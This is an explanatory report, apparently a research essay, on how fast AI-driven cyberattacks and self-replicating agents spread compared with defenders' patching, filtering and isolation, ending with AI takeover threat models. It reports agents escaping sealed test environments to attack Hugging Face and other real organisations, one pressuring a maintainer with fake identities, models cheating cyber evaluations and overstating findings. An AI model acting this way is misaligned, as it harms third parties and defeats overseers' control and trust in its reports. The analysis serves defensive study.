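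Outside reactions mostly concerned how much the experiments had proved. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the tests left out some security steps. *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, judged that the experiment's findings were tempered by the difficulties it revealed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a more basic objection that the experiments did not show self-replication at all, because the model in charge ran elsewhere.

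The objection holds for the Android test, in which GLM-5.2 did the work and a much weaker model spread. It does not apply to the Palisade chain, where each copy had the same parameters as its parent and carried out the next attack itself. A model has copied itself from host to host on data-centre GPUs, but researchers have shown only separate parts of the process on household devices.

In the Engadget feature *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems. That seems fair, at least for speed. Kimwolf reached two million devices, many of them the same kind of television box, and its owners did not have to wait for a language model to write each command at 0.39 tokens a second. A model could, however, enable a worm to deal with a device that its author had never seen.

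## AI agents in real and simulated intrusions

An AI agent can break into a network without copying itself there. The model runs on a server that the attacker rents or has stolen access to, and the agent sends commands to the victim's machines over the internet, as a human intruder would. This avoids the huge file transfers that slowed the self-copying agents. In a 2026 case, criminals using AI went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That is far slower than Slammer, but probably faster than most human crews.

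### Three kinds of speed

An attack at "machine speed" can mean one with many actions per second, one that hits many targets at once, or one that reaches its goal in a single target quickly. Suppose breaking into a company takes 200 sequential actions and an agent needs 15 seconds for each, so the intrusion takes 50 minutes. An attacker with 100 agents could break into 100 companies at once, performing almost seven actions a second in total, but each intrusion would still take 50 minutes.

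To shorten the 50 minutes, the attacker needs a faster model, a more capable one that wastes fewer actions, or a way to split the work between agents. Splitting the work helps with searching a large network or sorting stolen files, but it helps little when each step depends on the last, as when an agent needs a password from one machine to reach the next.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

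At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had first announced thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day. Even the corrected rate reveals little about how fast any one victim fell. Three requests a second, spread evenly over 30 targets, is one request per target every ten seconds. The agent that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described was faster than that, at about one command every three seconds. (Anthropic doesn't give the number of targets under attack at the peak.)

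Two worked examples in the full report give durations. In one, Claude took one to four hours to examine a target, find a flaw, get in and look around inside, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by intelligence value, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review.

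In total, the AI worked for 3 to 10 hours and people for 7 to 30 minutes. Skipping the reviews would have saved the attackers at most about 14 percent of the time. But these figures leave out the time the AI's results sat unread. If Claude finished at two in the morning and the operator came to work at nine, the attack lost seven hours. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign, so the waiting could easily have taken longer than the work.

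The operators also had to check what Claude told them. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. An agent loses only seconds to a false password if it tries the password immediately, but a human team could lose hours if they plan their next move around it. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but does not estimate how much time they wasted.

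The best-known figure from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about this figure. Anthropic based it partly on the volume of requests, which could inflate the AI's share because an agent makes hundreds of small requests for each human decision. Even if the estimate is right, it measures effort, not speed. If people still did 10 to 20 percent of their former work at their old pace, an attack could be at most five to ten times as fast, however quick the AI was.

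### One operator, dozens of victims

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical of misuse. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

| Attacker | Targets | Period | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
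| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | More than 40 companies' cloud accounts | About 34 hours | Login tokens for all of them, from one break-in |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies | About four days | Never reached the main goal, an unreleased Claude model |
| French-speaking activist | 42 organisations | About a month | Internal access to at least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Not given | At least three |

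The rates in this table vary with how similar the victims were. The ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software provider that held its customers' login tokens, which gave them access to the accounts of 40 companies, at an average of one company every 51 minutes. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked an AI company about every three hours by repeating an attack that had already worked, adapting it slightly each time. The activist, who built new tools for particular targets, got into one organisation every two days.

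Even the activist worked remarkably fast for one person. Anthropic's cases are strong evidence that AI lets a single operator attack many organisations at once, but they contain less evidence about how quickly an attacker can compromise any one organisation. Besides the three-hour takeover of a cloud system, Anthropic mentions a breach of a business software company that took "only hours" from first access to bulk data theft.

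The criminals in Anthropic's case took full control in three hours, while the median intruder in Sophos's sample took 11 hours to make a first attempt on the account server. But Anthropic selected its case for being notable, and some of the intruders in Sophos's sample may have been as fast. The criminals also began with a working token, so they did not have to break in. Data theft within hours is not unusual, since a quarter of the intruders in Palo Alto Networks' cases began stealing data within 72 minutes.

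AI may have saved more time before the attacks began, on work that the standard measures of attack speed don't include. The Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had agents search security and network products for unknown flaws. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rewrite its malware when security products detected it, automating another job that once took skilled people. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can introduce them. That depends on how long a rewrite takes, which Anthropic doesn't report.

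People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to profit from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. An operator who lets agents run unattended can attack more companies, but the damage to each depends on other things, such as what data it holds.

Such attacks seem to have increased sharply soon after the period that Anthropic covers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not as a new kind of attack. This matches Anthropic's cases, in which the attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing.

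The usual way of recording attacks makes it hard to measure how much faster they have become. In June 2026 Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of misuse with MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack or changes its plan without asking anyone. Anthropic thinks these behaviours determine an attack's speed and scale. An investigator could therefore file the same report for a break-in that took a person a week and one that took an agent an afternoon.

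### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI reports that agents running on these models began to get out of it on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into some of the systems that run Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were trying to find the answers to their test.

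*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by skybrian-links on a link-sharing site, quotes the company's unusually detailed reconstruction of an intrusion by AI agents. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems.

On average, that is one action every 22 seconds. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. The true rate was higher if the agents did things that left no recoverable trace. Although this was a swarm of agents, it seems to have worked far more slowly than the 2025 campaign, which made several requests a second. It still achieved a serious breach, so an attack evidently doesn't need a high rate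 of actions to succeed. A security team that looks only for inhumanly fast activity could miss an attack like this.

The attack was also slower than those of human criminals, who on average reach a second machine in under half an hour. But the agents had a harder start, because they first had to escape a closed environment, nobody had given them Hugging Face as a target, and they needed previously unknown flaws to get in.

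Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, which means detection took between two and five days. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse the attackers' log, which took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI, whose models were responsible, noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had first reached the internet. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

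The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them on 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for about three to four months. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything before it contacted them. Three to four months is much longer than Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, but the comparison is a little unfair to the victims, because an ordinary intruder stays and keeps producing evidence, whereas these models stopped when their test runs ended.

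Anthropic doesn't say how long the models took to get in. It gives a duration for only one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it in that time, or one every four minutes on average. It reached them this quickly because, as with NotPetya's hijacked update, the machines fetched new software automatically, so the model did not have to attack any of them.

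The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had a similar incident while Anthropic was still investigating. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, against real people and organisations in ten of 122 test runs. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. An alert on the morning of 28 July led staff to look at the agents' activity, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

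In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. An attack like this has to wait for a human to respond, which may take five minutes or a week, so a faster model would not have helped.

All three organisations had switched off safeguards that they or the developers normally apply to these models. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

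### Attack ranges

An attack range is a simulated network on which researchers can measure how far an AI agent gets. Unlike with real intrusions, they can run the same attack many times, count the failures and compare models.

The most recent results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on multi-stage attacks, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. In a separate test on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

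Irregular does not report how long the runs took. At the same price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on the real products would have cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Astra probably used fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens would also make it faster if the two models produce text at the same speed.

AISI's ranges have the advantage of a human benchmark. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that ends with the takeover of a company's whole network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

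| When reported | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of the 32 steps on average |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average, full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Full takeover in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly the whole attack |

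(All results are for "The Last Ones" unless the table names the other range. They come from AISI and from The Decoder's reports on its work.)

It is tempting to conclude that AI now does 20 hours of work much faster than people. The results don't establish that, because AISI limited the models by tokens, not by hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. Such budgets normally include everything the model reads, and an agent rereads its earlier work constantly, so the model writes only a small part of the total. Suppose it writes 100 tokens a second. If it writes 2 million of the 100 million tokens, the writing takes five and a half hours. If it writes 10 million, the writing takes 28 hours, which is longer than the experts would need. (The writing speed and both shares are only illustrative.)

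AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves doubles every few months. Researchers measure that length by how long a task takes people, so the trend does not measure how fast models work. A model that progresses from two-hour tasks to 20-hour tasks has become more capable, but it may work no faster.

The success rates affect speed indirectly, because an attacker can run several attempts at once. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, five attempts have an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5), in about the time that one attempt takes. On a range, each attempt gets a fresh copy of the network, but in a real company all five agents would be working on the same machines, and a mistake by one could alert the security team to the others.

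An attacker could afford to target many companies. The Decoder reports that 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and run them without a provider who might close the account. With GLM-5.2, one attempt on each of 30 companies would cost about $1,400, at 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 would not get as far as the leading models, though. It performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones", where downloadable models were about seven months behind the best closed ones.

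All of AISI's results come from simulated networks where the agents started with initial access. AISI notes that these networks have no security staff or defensive software, and that agents lose nothing by setting off alerts. The agents can therefore work fast, whereas a real intruder who tries 50 passwords in a minute risks being caught and may have to wait an hour between tries. Irregular's tests suggest that stealth has improved much less than other skills. On tasks about evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, although GPT-6 Astra had improved substantially almost everywhere else. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

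Cheating may also have inflated some of the success rates. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut through a simulation may finish early without showing that it could do the same to a company. But AISI has also found that models achieve more with larger budgets, so a determined attacker could do better than the tests indicate.

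### Which stages has AI shortened?

Measuring how much time AI saves would require timing the same attack with and without it. None of the real cases includes this test, so the best available method is to compare the few published times with figures for other intrusions.

| Stage | Published time with AI | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a target, finding a flaw and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | None |
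| Reaching a second machine | None | 29 minutes on average for criminals, some of whom use AI |
| Gaining full control | About 3 hours, from a stolen token | 11 hours, the median to a first attempt on the account server |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | None |
| Rewriting malware after detection | None | None |
| Destroying backups and encrypting | None | None |

AI agents most plausibly save time in the stages that consist mostly of reading and writing. An agent can read the documentation of an unfamiliar system in seconds and sort thousands of stolen files without getting tired. Anthropic says Claude examined targets in a fraction of the time human hackers would have needed, which is easy to believe even though it gives no number. Defenders at Hugging Face did a similar task, log analysis, in hours instead of days.

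Gaining full control is the stage that matters most for an AI that wants to keep what it seizes, but the evidence for this stage only compares one selected case with the median for a different group of victims. AI probably shortened that attack, but these figures don't show whether it made the attack two or ten times as fast. AI may save little time in the later stages of an extortion attack, because disk speed limits encryption and criminals often wait for a night or weekend when the victim's staff are away.

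It would not be hard to compare the speeds of AI agents and human experts directly on at least one attack. AISI already estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", and models now complete it often enough to time. AISI would need to publish how many hours each successful run took, along with the tokens used. Adding a security team to the range would then show how much an agent has to slow down to avoid being caught.

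## How fast defenders patch, filter and isolate

In the logistic model, patching hosts before an outbreak lowers N, the number of vulnerable hosts. Blocking traffic or disconnecting machines during the outbreak gives each infected host less time to find new victims. Organisations usually take weeks to patch all their hosts, while software can disconnect a suspicious computer in about two minutes.

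### When attackers start

Mandiant's figure for the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. Help Net Security gives minus one day for 2024 and repeats Mandiant's estimate of minus seven days for 2025.

The average time from patch to first exploit combines flaws that attackers used before a patch existed (zero-days) with flaws they first used afterwards. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) counts 97 zero-days and 41 flaws first exploited after a patch among the exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023. If attackers first exploit seven of ten flaws 20 days before the patch and the other three flaws 23 days after it, the average is about minus seven days, but an organisation that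 patches promptly still has three weeks to fix those three. In the 2023 data, attackers were most likely to first exploit an already patched flaw within a month of the patch, and Help Net Security reports that they had exploited nearly all of these flaws within six months.

A surge in zero-days doesn't seem to explain the fall since 2023. Google Cloud counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. But Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of serious new vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The median time from publication to listing in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. That median is above zero partly because CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack.

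### How long patching takes

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study covers patching at more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Most of the vulnerabilities never got a full fix, so the 43-day median presumably covers only those that did.

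The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of instances, apparently meaning one flaw on one host, were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, have no prospect of a fix soon.

Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting an instance to closing it, compared with Verizon's 43. The most likely explanation is that Abbasi counts each host separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has patched every affected host. A company with 100 vulnerable hosts might patch half of them in nine days but need 43 to patch the last one, a forgotten server in a branch office. This would also explain why organisations closed 65 percent of instances within four weeks but fully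 fixed only 26 percent of flaws.

Verizon's report suggests that these records may show a "speed of light" for patching, a human limit that more tools and staff can't raise. Abbasi agrees, but the figures in the same article count against it. Organisations had 295.8 million instances to fix in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025. Based on the shares still open, they closed about 216 million within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, nearly 60 percent more. They fell behind because the work grew even faster, although some of that growth may only mean that Qualys was monitoring more computers. Qualys also promotes automated patching as the solution, so it has an interest in saying that the limit is real.

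British public bodies now fix security flaws faster. The UK government's press release *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (2026) describes a service that scans 6,000 of them for flaws, tells the right people how to fix each one and follows up until they have. The median time to fix flaws in domain records, which direct visitors to the right website, fell from 50 days to 8. For other flaws, it fell from 53 days to 32. These times start at the alert, so they exclude the time a flaw existed before the scan found it. The time for other flaws may have fallen less because patching a busy server is harder than correcting a domain record.

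Together, Mandiant's figure of minus seven days and Verizon's of 43 suggest that some hosts stay vulnerable for about 50 days after a flaw is first exploited. This is a rough estimate, because one figure is a mean, the other is a median, and they cover different sets of flaws. Most organisations are also not the first victim, so a patch installed after the first attack elsewhere can still protect them. Microsoft's patch would have protected anyone who installed it in the 59 days before WannaCry.

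### Fewer vulnerable hosts, slower worms

A scanning worm's doubling time is ln 2/K, where K is the rate at which each infected host finds victims. K is proportional to N, the number of vulnerable hosts, so halving N doubles the doubling time. The table applies patching shares from Abbasi to two old worms.

| Share of hosts still vulnerable | Code Red doubles every | Code Red infects 90% of them in | Slammer doubles every | Slammer infects 90% of them in |
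|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 minutes | 8.3 hours | 9.9 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 50% | 46 minutes | 16 hours | 20 seconds | 6.1 minutes |
| 35% (day 28 in 2025) | 66 minutes | 22 hours | 28 seconds | 8.4 minutes |
| 9% (the long tail) | 4.3 hours | 3.2 days | 1.8 minutes | 29 minutes |

(The calculations assume one infected host at the start and no congestion. Code Red has 359,000 vulnerable hosts in the first row and makes six scans a second, and Slammer has 75,000 and makes 4,000.)

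If 91 percent of the vulnerable hosts had been patched, Code Red would have taken several working days to spread instead of one, long enough for people to organise a response. Slammer would still have finished spreading in half an hour, but with 6,750 vulnerable hosts to infect instead of 75,000. Against a very fast worm, patching mainly limits the damage and gives defenders little extra time.

Patching similarly slows an AI-driven worm that can't tell in advance which hosts have the patch, because more of its attempts fail. If each attempt takes 54 minutes, as in the chain of copies timed by Air and colleagues, cutting the success rate from 80 percent to 40 percent would lengthen the worm's doubling time from 64 minutes to 111. The benefit is smaller if the worm can switch to another flaw on the same host. Patching does nothing against a worm or an intruder that logs in with a working password,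 as NotPetya did.

### Simulated quarantines

Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worm outbreaks in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) to find how quickly a defence has to react. They compared address blocking, in which every host ignores traffic from a list of infected machines, with content filtering, which recognises and drops the worm's packets whatever their source. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of vulnerable hosts after 24 hours in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks.

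Address blocking has to block infected hosts one by one. Like repair, it stops a worm only if it cuts off the average infected host before that host finds a victim. This means K × R must be less than 1, where R is the time the defence needs to block a host. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts and ten probes a second, the values Moore and colleagues used for Code Red, K × R reaches 1 when R is 20 minutes. They found the same limit in their simulations.

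Once defenders recognise a single copy of the worm, content filtering can stop all of them. Defenders therefore have until the worm has infected many hosts, which takes much longer than one infected host takes to find a victim.

| Probes a second from each infected host | Address blocking must act within | Content filtering must act within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code Red) | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
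| 1,000 | About 12 seconds | 2 minutes |

(The first row limits infections to 1 percent and the second to 10 percent. The 12 seconds come from the K × R rule, the other times from the paper.)

The paper also gives 18 minutes in one place for a limit of 1 percent. This is probably a mistake, because a worm ten times as fast as Code Red should reach 1 percent in 12 minutes, a tenth of Code Red's two hours.

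All these times assume that every host takes part and receives every warning at the same moment. When Moore and colleagues simulated partial defences, using the internet's routes from the day of the Code Red outbreak, the results were much worse. Filters around 75 percent of customer networks, switched on after two hours, still let Code Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 percent, because most traffic between networks crosses at least one of them. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent of vulnerable hosts, however quickly the providers reacted.

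Those 100 providers carried 98.9 percent of the routes between vulnerable hosts. If the remaining 1.1 percent had been spread evenly, filters at all 100 would have cut a worm's K to about a ninetieth of its value. Slammer would then have needed nearly five hours instead of three minutes to infect 90 percent of its hosts. The filters would only have slowed it, but five hours is long enough for people to disconnect and patch many servers.

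### Why people were too slow for Slammer

Slammer had 75,000 vulnerable hosts, and each infected host sent 4,000 scans a second. It therefore grew at first like a worm with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and 833 scans a second, which is close to the bottom row of the table. Address blocking would have had to stop each infected host within 14 seconds. A universal content filter would have had to be running within about a minute and a half to act before the worm infected 1 percent of vulnerable hosts, and within a little over two minutes to act before it infected 10 percent.

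To stop Slammer in that time, somebody would have had to notice the traffic, work out that it was a worm, write a filter that dropped its packets and little else, and persuade the operators of nearly every large network to install it. CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule, a demanding standard, allows ten minutes just for understanding an intrusion. Many sites filtered Slammer within an hour, but it had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines long before then. Only much slower worms left people time to intervene, as they did with WannaCry's kill switch.

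Some defences work before anyone has detected a worm. One is a limit on how often a computer may contact machines it has never contacted before. Moore and colleagues say this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much effect on ordinary use. Every host would need the limit. Even then, a worm would spread exponentially, and Slammer would have infected 90 percent of its hosts in about 32 minutes.

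Content filtering works less well if copies of a worm differ, and no better than address blocking if every copy is unique. An AI-driven worm that works out a new attack for each host comes close to the second case. Defenders would then have to isolate each infected host before it infects another, but the worm's slowness would help them. If an attempt takes 54 minutes and succeeds a third of the time, an infected host needs about 2.7 hours on average to make a copy. A competent security team can disconnect a machine faster than that if it knows which one. But the median intrusion goes unnoticed for 14 days, so detecting the worm would be harder than reacting to it. The team would also have to find nearly every copy, because one missed copy could start the outbreak again.

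### Two minutes to isolate a laptop

Security software can now isolate a computer without waiting for a person, blocking all its network connections except those the security service needs to monitor it. Microsoft, which was previewing this feature in Defender in May 2026, published the timeline of one case at QNET, a direct-selling company.

A malicious program ran on an employee's computer at 09:23:20, and two detection systems raised alerts within the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to compare the alerts with other evidence and decide what to do, then 14 seconds to start isolating the computer and 12 to finish, for a total of 128 seconds. Deciding whether the attack was real took four-fifths of that time, so disconnecting the computer faster would have saved little time.

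In the simple model of breakout times, with CrowdStrike's mean of 29 minutes, about 7 percent of criminal intruders would reach a second machine within 128 seconds. But the 128 seconds run from the first alert to isolation, and the employee had opened the malicious file earlier, between 08:30 and 09:22. Isolation therefore came between 3 and 55 minutes after the employee opened the file. In 55 minutes, nearly twice the mean breakout time, an intruder could have reached other machines.

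In an attack in early 2024 on an organisation with about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers, Microsoft's security software began responding automatically within two minutes of detection and saved more than 2,000 devices from encryption. The servers ran a competitor's software. Microsoft chose this case to promote its product, so it is better evidence of what the product can do than of what it usually does. Cyber Security News reports that ransomware attacks are stopped in three minutes on average, but this figure also seems to come from Microsoft.

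Some older defences, such as segmentation, need no reaction time because they are in place before the attack. Segmentation divides a network so that hosts in one part can't freely contact hosts in another. If a company splits 1,000 hosts into ten isolated segments of 100, a worm that gets into one segment can reach only those 100. The boundaries don't help if the attacker steals an administrator password that works in all ten. Mandiant therefore advises organisations to separate the systems that manage the rest of the network, and to keep backups and a place to restore them out of reach of the main account server.

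Account lockout blocks an account after a set number of failed logins. It reacts almost instantly to password guessing, including by an AI agent, but does not stop an intruder who has the right password. *Account Lockouts*, a research poster from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, points out that attackers can also deliberately enter wrong passwords to lock legitimate users out.

### The cost of false alarms

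Microsoft says it isolates devices only when it can maintain 99 percent precision, meaning 99 of every 100 isolations are correct. If the system isolated 200 computers a year at one company, about two would be healthy. Most companies could tolerate that for laptops, the kind of machine the new feature covers. Precision doesn't count attacks the software misses or acts on late, and a stricter threshold would produce more of both.

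Automatic defences may also make many errors at once. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a test by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Enriquez simulated an intruder in a network with 18 accounts to see whether an attacker could turn Defender's automatic response against the network's owner. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could use the network's account system. A large company would probably lose a smaller share of its accounts, because a response to several suspicious accounts can easily disable every account in a network this small. But the company might still lose the accounts of the administrators needed to repair the damage.

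Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025, when an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. This automatic response worked, but the company's analysts didn't realise their own software was responsible. They thought the attacker was spreading and called in the security leadership.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave the automatic response on, because even a few extra minutes can let an attacker do serious harm, and to exempt particular users or devices where necessary. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams hesitate to let software act alone. To reassure them, it first runs new detectors in a mode that only records what they would have done, and it lets the teams undo every automatic action.

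Automatic isolation seems worthwhile for most computers, since an hour without a laptop costs far less than a ransomware attack. It is much harder to justify for a hospital's patient records or a factory's control system, where a false alarm could do as much damage as an intruder. Organisations have good reason to keep a person in charge of isolating such systems, although these are often the systems an attacker most wants to control.

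### Does AI help defenders or attackers first?

AI already helps defenders detect attacks and sort alerts faster. Microsoft attributes its 128 seconds to AI that connects alerts from different sources, and Hugging Face's agents analysed the attackers' log in hours instead of days. AI can also find flaws before attackers do. Halstead and Righetti note that in 2025 the leading models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits. That favoured defenders, because they can fix a flaw without the exploit that an attacker would need.

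The gap closed in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model was far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Attackers have started to use AI to write exploits too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

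The best reason to expect AI to help attackers first is that defenders' delays are mostly organisational. Suppose a company takes 43 days to install a patch, spending five days assessing and testing it and 38 waiting for approval and for times when it can switch machines off. If AI makes the assessment and testing ten times as fast, the company still needs 38.5 days. An attacker doesn't have to wait for approval, and the same speed-up would cut the time needed to write an exploit from five days to half a day.

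Finding flaws faster can make the backlog worse. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that two programmes for handling reports of software flaws closed because demand exceeded what they could handle. One was run by the cURL project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool. The median organisation in Verizon's study had 16 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and Verizon expects AI to bring another influx of patches.

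Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI has already cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The press release gives no measurements to support this. The fastest attackers may need only hours, but Rapid7's median of five days suggests that this is not typical. Both companies' data predate the 2026 models, so they can't show how much AI has helped attackers since then. CISA (2026) was more cautious in June, warning that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

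Attackers probably gain first against organisations that patch by hand, though the evidence for this comes more from patching data than from measurements of AI. Defenders should gain soonest where nobody has to approve the response, such as on laptops that update themselves and can be isolated automatically. The British scanning service cut fix times by telling the right person what to do, so organisational delays can shrink too.

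AI developers could also give defenders a head start. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters about letting vetted defenders use a powerful model for four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk from worms, compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough. Four months is nearly three times Verizon's median of 43 days to fully fix a vulnerability, but that median seems to leave out the three-quarters of vulnerabilities that organisations had not fully fixed.

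## From infected machines to control: how quickly could an AI seize networked systems?

Slammer infected nearly all of its targets before anybody could write a filter for it, and AI agents can now break into companies with little human help. Together, these facts suggest that an AI could take over the world's computer networks before anyone managed to stop it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

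1. Worms have spread faster than people could respond.
2. An AI could attack at machine speed, so it could spread at least as fast as those worms.
3. An AI could reach most of the networks that matter.
4. An AI that gets its code onto a system controls that system.
5. Therefore, an AI could seize the world's networks before anyone reacted.

Shorter versions jump from premise 2 to the conclusion, which doesn't follow without premises 3 and 4.

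### The case for speed

The best-known writers on AI takeover rely less on fast worms than this argument does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that prepares in secret and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AIs turn on people who have already given them a central role in the economy and the armed forces. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict that a much smarter opponent would win, but not which route it would take.

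The research organisation METR has a threat model closer to a worm, called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues point out that stopping a spreading population of such agents would require disabling every copy.

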